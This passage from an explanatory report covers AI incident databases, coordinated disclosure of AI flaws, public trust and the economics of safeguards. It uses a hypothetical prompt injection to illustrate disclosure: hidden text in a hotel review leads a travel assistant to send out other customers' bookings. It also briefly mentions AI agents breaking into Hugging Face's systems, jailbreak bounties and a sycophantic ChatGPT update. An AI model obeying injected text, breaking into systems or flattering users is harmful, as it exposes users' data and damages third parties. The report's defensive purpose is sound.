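The two lists together hold 440 different incidents, so they have missed about 560.

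This fails when both lists draw on the same newspapers. Suppose there really were 1,000 incidents, but the press covered only 400. List 1 picks up half of those, which is 200, and list 2 picks up three-quarters, which is 300. Even if the editors choose independently, the expected overlap is 400 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 150, and the estimate becomes

N ≈ 200 × 300 ÷ 150 = 400

That is the number of incidents the press covered, and it leaves out the other 600. All the numbers here are invented, but the three real databases share this problem. The estimate can also be too high, because m is too small if researchers fail to notice that two entries describe the same event. A better second list would come from somewhere other than the press, such as hospital records or complaints to a welfare office.

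### What organisations do after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues published the largest study of the records, first posted in March 2026. They used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the three databases and had the language model GPT-5-mini list what anyone did in response to the incident. The model found a response in 6,902 articles. It then gave each set of responses up to five labels from a list of 32, though nine records were lost to a formatting error.

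| Response | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 482 (43%) | 399 (33%) | 1,369 (30%) |
| Reporting the incident | 474 (42%) | 362 (30%) | 1,327 (29%) |
| Action by courts or police | 253 (22%) | 269 (22%) | 1,113 (24%) |
| Classified entries | 1,127 | 1,218 | 4,548 |

In between a fifth and a quarter of the entries, a system or its use was restricted or withdrawn. Open denial appeared in only 3 to 4%, but news outlets rarely report a company's silence, so the true share of companies that avoid responsibility is probably higher.

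To check the labels, two people independently classified 300 of the records. Their agreement score is the number of labels both people chose divided by the number that either chose. If one person chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit", and the other chooses those two plus "compensation", they agree on two labels out of three, which gives a score of 0.67. Over the whole sample, the two people scored 0.66 and chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of the records. The model's labels scored 0.76 when compared with one person's and 0.81 when compared with the other's.

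The model agreed with each of the two people more than they agreed with each other, which is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way. They worked from the names of the labels without the definitions, and the two people saw the model's list of responses, not the article. In a separate check, another model judged that 87% of the listed responses were faithful to the articles. Some of the listed responses were mistakes. For example, after an engineer interrupted a company event, the list included his removal from the hall and an executive's reply, "I heard your protest, thank you."

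The study's researchers stress that they can't tell whether any response worked. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, and the airline said it would update the chatbot. The entry records that promise, but nobody checked whether the airline kept it. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers used the first report linked to each incident, which may well predate any repair. This probably helps to explain why investigations top the table. Lawsuits and fines are also easier for journalists to see than software changes. To find out what works, someone would have to return to the same systems a year or two later and check whether the failure had recurred.

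### Finding failures that repeat

The AI Incident Database calls an event a "variant" if it has similar causes, harms and technology to an earlier incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeated failure should count as one incident or many. For prevention, it is more useful to recognise the repetition in time than to decide how to count it.

Russo and colleagues automated a simpler step, matching new reports to incidents already in the database. They trained a model on 3,805 reports of 815 incidents to compare the meaning of the texts. The correct incident was among the model's top three suggestions 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard keyword search. When the model had only the titles, its score fell to 77%. The tool would save editors work, but every report in the test belonged to a known incident, so the test didn't measure whether the tool can detect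 new ones. Another limitation is that it matches reports of the same event, while an engineer wants to find the same mistake in a different product.

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) addresses that second problem by linking past incidents to systems organisations use now. A school district about to buy a gun detector, for instance, would want to see the Kenwood incident before deciding who receives the alerts. News reports may be enough for a lesson like that, because it concerns people and procedures, but they help much less with a fault inside a model. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes recent criticism that relying on the media limits what anyone can learn from the database.

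### What the database's founder thinks has not worked

Sean McGregor, who began the AI Incident Database in 2018, expected companies and governments to build their own incident collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he concedes that this has not happened as he hoped.

His explanation is mainly legal. A record of an AI incident documents harm, which a plaintiff has to prove. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits were pending. Governments could collect the records, but powerful companies would resist a programme that made them easier to sue.

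McGregor advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. He advises governments to start with security incidents, for which they have experience and political support. Both suggestions are realistic, but they sacrifice a good deal. Lessons handled by one company's legal department will probably not reach its competitors, and the database was originally meant to spread such lessons. Starting with security would leave out the Arkansas home-care algorithm and Amsterdam's welfare model, since nobody attacked either. McGregor hopes that governments will broaden their collections later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June, would define the full range of terms, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, and open a path to federal reporting.

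### Competing report forms

If companies and governments start sharing incident data, they will need to record the same facts. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that most jurisdictions lack standard categories, procedures and certification for AI incident reporting. Sidhu and colleagues compared three proposed formats, which differ in purpose.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
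|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Product identity, such as serial number and software version | How and where people used it, and how autonomous it was | Detailed technical documents |
| The cause | Likely cause first, root cause in a later report | Detailed categories from the start | Detailed categories from the start |
| The harm | Focuses on users | Covers many groups, such as children and businesses | Adds how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |

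The Commission's approach to causes seems best for a first report, because a company rarely knows the root cause in the first few days. Its approach to victims is too narrow. The student whom police handcuffed at Kenwood was not a user of the gun detector, and Hugging Face was not a user of the agents that broke into its systems. According to McGregor, the OECD's format prompted work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. A standard could keep the first report short and still include room to list everyone affected.

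### Reporting a flaw before it does harm

An outsider may find a weakness in an AI system before it hurts anyone. McGregor counts flaw reports among the "incident analogues" that companies already collect, along with complaints and bug reports. Companies find flaw reports easier to write down because they describe what a system could do and don't have to name a victim.

Software security has an established routine for flaw reports from outsiders, called coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in a hotel review makes a travel company's AI assistant send her the bookings of other customers.

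1. Report. She tells the travel company privately and includes the hidden text, the date and what the assistant did.
2. Triage. The company reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and works out who can repair it. The weakness may lie in its own software or in the model it bought from a developer.
3. Fix. The company can cut off the assistant's access to bookings that day. The developer may need months to train a model that resists the trick.
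4. Notice to others. Somebody warns the other companies whose assistants use the same model or the same design.
5. Publication. She and the company publish the details on an agreed date, often about 90 days after the report, so that customers know and other engineers can learn from it.

OpenAI completed part of this sequence in July, when it told JFrog about the weaknesses its agents had exploited. The fourth step is easier for ordinary software because a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each publicly known flaw a standard name. Companies can then check whether they use the affected product. A trick that works on several AI models is harder to catalogue by product and version.

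The second step is also harder with AI, because a model may respond differently each time. If the hidden text works once in 50 attempts, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a chance of

0.98^20 ≈ 67%

of seeing nothing wrong. It takes about 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. A report that omits the number of attempts, the model version and the settings can easily lead an honest company to dismiss a real flaw.

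*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard report form, a safe harbour for researchers and a shared coordination centre. The form would deal with missing details like these. The centre would help with the fourth step, since the researcher can't know which companies use the same model and the travel company has little reason to warn its competitors.

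The safe harbour protects outsiders who deliberately make a product misbehave. Protections in aviation cover workers who admit mistakes, and those proposed for frontier developers cover companies. The company that makes the product could close the outsider's account under its terms of service or threaten to sue her, so she needs it to promise to do neither. Even then, its promise does not bind a prosecutor or the hotel site where she posted the review.

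Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI began paying outsiders for security flaws in April 2023 but excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what its models say. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. Such programmes reward the flaws that a company has decided to look for, so their rules may not cover a sycophantic chatbot or a biased fraud model. The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 can examine much more, but they have the company's agreement, which uninvited researchers lack. The US agencies' ten voluntary practices for developers do include giving outsiders a way to report problems.

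One good objection to a broad safe harbour is that a criminal caught probing a system could claim to be a researcher. Conditions can deal with much of this, for example by requiring researchers to use test accounts, stop once they have shown the flaw and delete any personal data. Another is that companies may receive thousands of trivial reports, especially now that AI can write them. A standard form makes those reports quicker to reject but also easier to produce.

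Publication is the most difficult issue. A deadline pushes a slow company to act, but if the only real fix is a new model, publishing the method after 90 days gives it to attackers while it still works. It would be better to disclose on time that the flaw exists and withhold the exact method for as long as the company can show progress.

### Whether the reports have changed anything

There is little evidence that database entries lead companies to change their products. McGregor writes that the database has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers to build safer systems, and he cites its influence on the OECD and the press, but he does not name a product that a company changed because of an entry. Companies could make such changes without announcing them, particularly if lawyers are involved.

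The records include cases in which a regulator forced a change. In 2023, after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several violations and then restored the service. But the authority was responding to the breach, and the database entry only recorded its response.

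Outsiders who tested or observed a particular system have a better record. Austin's school district used its bus cameras to count Waymo's violations, and its reports gave federal regulators reason to doubt that the company's repair had worked. Waymo had already found the original fault, however, so the district mainly helped by exposing the problem.

The clearest evidence that testing by outsiders can lead companies to fix flaws comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies the results before publishing them. Within seven months all three had released new versions, and Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).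 Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

This is not a controlled experiment, since the first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos, and the three companies it named may have been planning improvements anyway. They could also have tuned their software to the published photographs. Still, the audit gave their engineers a measured fault in a named product and a test they could rerun after fixing it, which news stories seldom provide.

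## Effects on public trust and the economy

Companies and governments often justify preventing and reporting AI incidents by saying that the work builds public trust and pays for itself. Experiments show that an AI failure reduces trust, even in systems that weren't involved, but there is little evidence that reporting or apologising restores much of it. A safeguard can be well worth its cost for society as a whole and still lose money for the company that pays for it, because others may bear much of the loss it prevents.

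### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Raising trust without making the system more trustworthy can do harm. For example, the first version of Epic's sepsis model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases in a University of Michigan test, so a nurse who was reassured by the absence of an alert might have watched the missed patients less closely.

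Employees also sometimes trust AI too much. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Those who made mistakes needed a more reliable tool or less trust in the one they had. A fall in trust is sometimes a good result, because an honest report about a bad system ought to lower trust in it.

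### What people say in surveys

A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked people how willing they were to trust AI, either in general or in one use such as healthcare. Only 46% were at least "somewhat willing", though 58% considered AI systems trustworthy. More people had confidence in the systems' technical ability (65%) than in their safety and ethics (52%).

In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%. These trends fit poorly with the claim that adoption depends on trust. Individuals who trusted AI more did use it more often (a correlation of 0.48), but employers evidently adopted it even as public trust fell.

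The survey's best evidence for regulation is a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor combined a belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. But Gillespie and colleagues caution that such models don't establish causes. Someone who already trusts AI will probably also say that the laws are good enough. Also, 83% of respondents judged the safeguards without knowing of any law or policy on AI in their own country.

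Of the respondents, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that came with assurances, such as accuracy monitoring or a human override. An independent third-party check was the least persuasive assurance, at 74%, and the list did not include incident reporting. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and KPMG, which helped fund the study, sells this kind of assurance.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 63%. The two polls differed in wording and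 method, but their similar results suggest that the summer's incidents did not change many minds on this question.

Polls on trust get different results depending on whether they ask about AI itself or the businesses using it. In a poll on 13–16 February, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount, while 58% trusted it not much or not at all. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%.

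Visible regulation may not reassure people who doubt the regulator. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of registered voters lacked faith that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a view that has hardly changed since 2023. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

### How one failure affects trust in other systems

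Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested how news of a failure spreads distrust. In one experiment, 205 people read an article about the Arkansas home-care algorithm, but for half of them, the article attributed the same mistakes to a person instead. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky.

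The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. If you picked one reader from each group at random, there would be about a 60% chance that the one who had read about the algorithm was more pessimistic. In three similar experiments the effect ranged from 0.34 to 0.55, and people who worked or had trained in computing reacted much like everyone else.

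Longoni and colleagues found that people see algorithms as much more alike than human workers. When they told readers that the algorithms had little in common, the effect disappeared. A careless company's failure can therefore reduce customers' trust in careful ones. All of these companies would benefit from preventing the failure, but the careless company has no reason to consider its competitors' losses.

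Some errors also damage trust more than they should. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. It also describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, in which equally unhelpful answers reduced trust more when they were less like what a person would expect to hear. Software that mistakes a bag of Doritos for a gun may therefore alarm the public more than a subtle error in a benefits formula that hurts thousands of people.

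Distrust and blame don't always go together. Earlier research reviewed by Longoni and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm faster than a human adviser after seeing a mistake, unless the algorithm can learn. But people blame a company less when an algorithm rather than a person caused the harm, and they are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. So public anger may be a weak check on a biased welfare model.

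### Whether an apology or explanation restores trust

Most experiments on winning back trust involve robots. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes an analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert that combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. It compared robots that tried to repair trust after a failure with robots that did nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

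Individual studies sometimes have more hopeful results. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites one in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. But a promise is risky if the failure might happen again. In the experiment behind *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke its promise lost more trust than one that had only apologised. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises all stopped restoring trust as failures accumulated. Waymo took this risk when it said its cars had become better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, and the violations continued.

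Public trust also depends on whether people think the failure was a mistake or a decision. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led participants into a hazard. Some partners explained that they had failed to detect it, which repaired every kind of trust the researchers measured. Others explained that they had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk, which restored trust in their ability but not in their goodwill or integrity. By this reasoning, Cruise could have recovered more easily from its software's error than from its staff's silence about it.

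The studies conflict on whether to accept blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports an experiment in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites other experiments in which accepting blame worked better than denial, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. If shifting blame does work, a company could regain trust without fixing anything. That is a good reason to judge its response by whether it fixed the problem.

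These experiments tested what a robot said, usually in short encounters, while a company's relationship with the public lasts much longer. An outside audit or a regulator's order might reassure people more, because the company can't write it for itself. So far, support for this idea comes mainly from surveys like KPMG's, in which people guess how they would react.

### Driverless cars after well-known crashes

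The motoring association AAA regularly asks about 1,000 Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In late 2017, 63% of drivers said yes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the next month the figure was 73%. It was still 71% in early 2019.

The Cruise crash had no such effect. AAA found that 68% of respondents were afraid in early 2023, before the crash, 66% in early 2024, after it, and 61% in early 2025. The figure had also risen from 55% to 68% between 2022 and 2023 without a crash as famous as Uber's, so a ten-point change after one event suggests but doesn't show that the event caused it.

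National polls are also a poor guide to what people do when a robotaxi is available. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. Much of that growth came from adding cars and cities, but people still had to be willing to ride.

### What incidents cost companies

Economists often estimate the cost of bad news with an event study, which compares a company's share price with what the market's movement would predict:

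abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. The market falls by 1% on the day the company announces an AI incident, so the expected return is −1.2%. If the shares fall by 3.2%, the abnormal return is −2%, a loss of $100 million for a company worth $5 billion.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell, and they fell more at small firms and in recent years. The falls were largest for inaccurate systems, followed by unsafe ones, then breaches of privacy, and smallest for unfair systems, so a company with a biased model gets the weakest financial warning. Investors care about what a failure will cost the company, which may have little to do with how badly it hurts other people.

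*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger average loss of 21.04%, with a fall of 0.13% across the financial industry. But it covers only five firms. If one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would also be 21%, so the figure is weak evidence of the loss from a typical incident.

Such effects can disappear with better statistical methods. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined cyber incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant abnormal return across the market after adjusting for share prices' tendency to swing more around such events and to move together. The studies of AI incidents may have the same problem. Event studies also leave out private companies and unannounced incidents, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026)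 notes that they measure the cost investors expect, not the actual cost.

Cruise shows how large a private loss can be. The value of its shares, which the company set for its employees, fell from $24.27 to $11.80 between the third and fourth quarters of 2023. Doubts about robotaxis in general contributed to the fall, but the suspension of Cruise's permits must explain a good part of it. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business, but most of that was spent before the crash and can't be counted as a loss caused by it.

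### When a safeguard pays for itself

A safeguard pays for a company if

cost < fall in incident probability × company's loss per incident + profit from added use

The last term covers customers who use the product more because it is safer. In the invented example below, a safeguard costs $300,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 4% to 1%. Each incident causes $20 million in total damage.

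| Illustrative yearly figures | Company bears all the loss | Company bears 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss per incident | $20 million | $4 million |
| Expected loss avoided (3% × loss) | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Profit from added use | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of safeguard | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Company's net gain | $350,000 | −$130,000 |

The safeguard prevents $600,000 of expected damage in both columns. When outsiders bear 80% of the loss, though, a company that cares only about profit won't buy it. The company has to bear at least 42% of the loss before the purchase makes sense:

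($300,000 − $50,000) ÷ $600,000 ≈ 42%

This is the main economic case for regulation. Hugging Face and the disabled people in Arkansas both bore losses from systems that other organisations ran. A government can require the safeguard, make the company liable for the harm, or impose fines. To close the $130,000 gap, the fine would have to be about $4.3 million per incident, or about $8.7 million if only half of incidents came to light. Fines therefore work much better when there is a reliable way to find out what happened.

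### Insurance for AI failures

Insurers could charge companies less for safer practice. In the second column above, the safeguard reduces expected claims from $160,000 a year to $40,000. An insurer could therefore offer a discount of up to $120,000 to a company that keeps good logs and has tested its shut-off, and could send an auditor to check. Insurance turns an uncertain future cost into a bill that managers see every year. But the discount can't exceed the loss that the company would have had to pay for, so insurance does nothing about harm for which nobody can hold the company liable.

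Some insurers would rather avoid the risks of AI. Many American insurers use standard forms from Verisk, which since January 2026 have included optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Other insurers see a new market. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from underperforming AI tools through the start-up Armilla. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year, planning to combine insurance, audits and a safety standard for AI agents.

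Insurance against AI incidents is hard to price. Suppose an insurer covers 100 similar companies for a year and receives no claims. By the rule of three, each company's yearly chance of a claim could still be as high as about 3%. If a claim costs $4 million, the fair premium before expenses could be anywhere from almost nothing to $120,000. Waiting for more data helps less than it would with house fires, because the companies will probably have changed AI models by then.

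Many companies may also make claims at the same time. If each of the 100 companies has an independent 1% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer expects about one claim a year. But if they all use the same model and one update breaks it, the insurer could owe $400 million at once. This makes a broad exclusion understandable, even if it leaves people harmed by the companies less likely to be paid.

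Better incident reporting would help with both problems, especially if reports named the underlying model and included near misses. Insurers could in turn share data on how many companies they cover and what those companies use AI for, which public incident databases lack.

### The costs of compliance, delay and disclosure

Safety rules impose fixed costs that a large company can spread over more customers. The best measurements come from privacy law. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found in 2022 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had driven about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones were added. Some of the lost apps may have had little value, but others were probably valuable.

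Reporting alone is much cheaper than that. NHTSA's estimates for its crash-reporting order work out to roughly two hours of paperwork per crash. The monitoring that finds incidents and the engineering that prevents them cost more. A small firm that could do only a tenth as much damage would spend $300,000 on the safeguard in the table to prevent $60,000 of expected harm, a net loss overall. This is a reason to scale duties to the possible harm. Company size is an imperfect measure of that harm, since a small vendor can supply the software that decides thousands of people's benefits.

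Unclear rules may be costly too. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 articles in *The Wall Street Journal* to test whether investors price different kinds of AI risk. One kind of news tended to signal clearer regulation and less uncertainty about policy. The shares most sensitive to this news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other common influences on returns. This may be because investors want extra return for holding companies that suffer when AI policy becomes less certain. That supports making rules clear, though not necessarily strict.

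When a product saves lives, the most serious objection to safety review is that it delays release. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled this for driverless cars in 2017 and found that allowing the cars on the road when they were only 10% safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The economist Ariel Stern measured delays for medical devices and found that the first high-risk device of a new type spent about seven months longer in FDA review than later ones. Some of the extra review presumably made the devices safer, but patients who needed them had to wait. By contrast, ChatGPT's users would have lost very little if OpenAI had held back its April 2025 update for another week to test it for sycophancy.

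Longoni's experiments suggest that disclosure can lower trust at first. When reporting is voluntary, a company that reports its failures may look worse than a competitor that hides them. Requiring every company to report reduces this disadvantage, because customers can no longer mistake a competitor's silence for a clean record.
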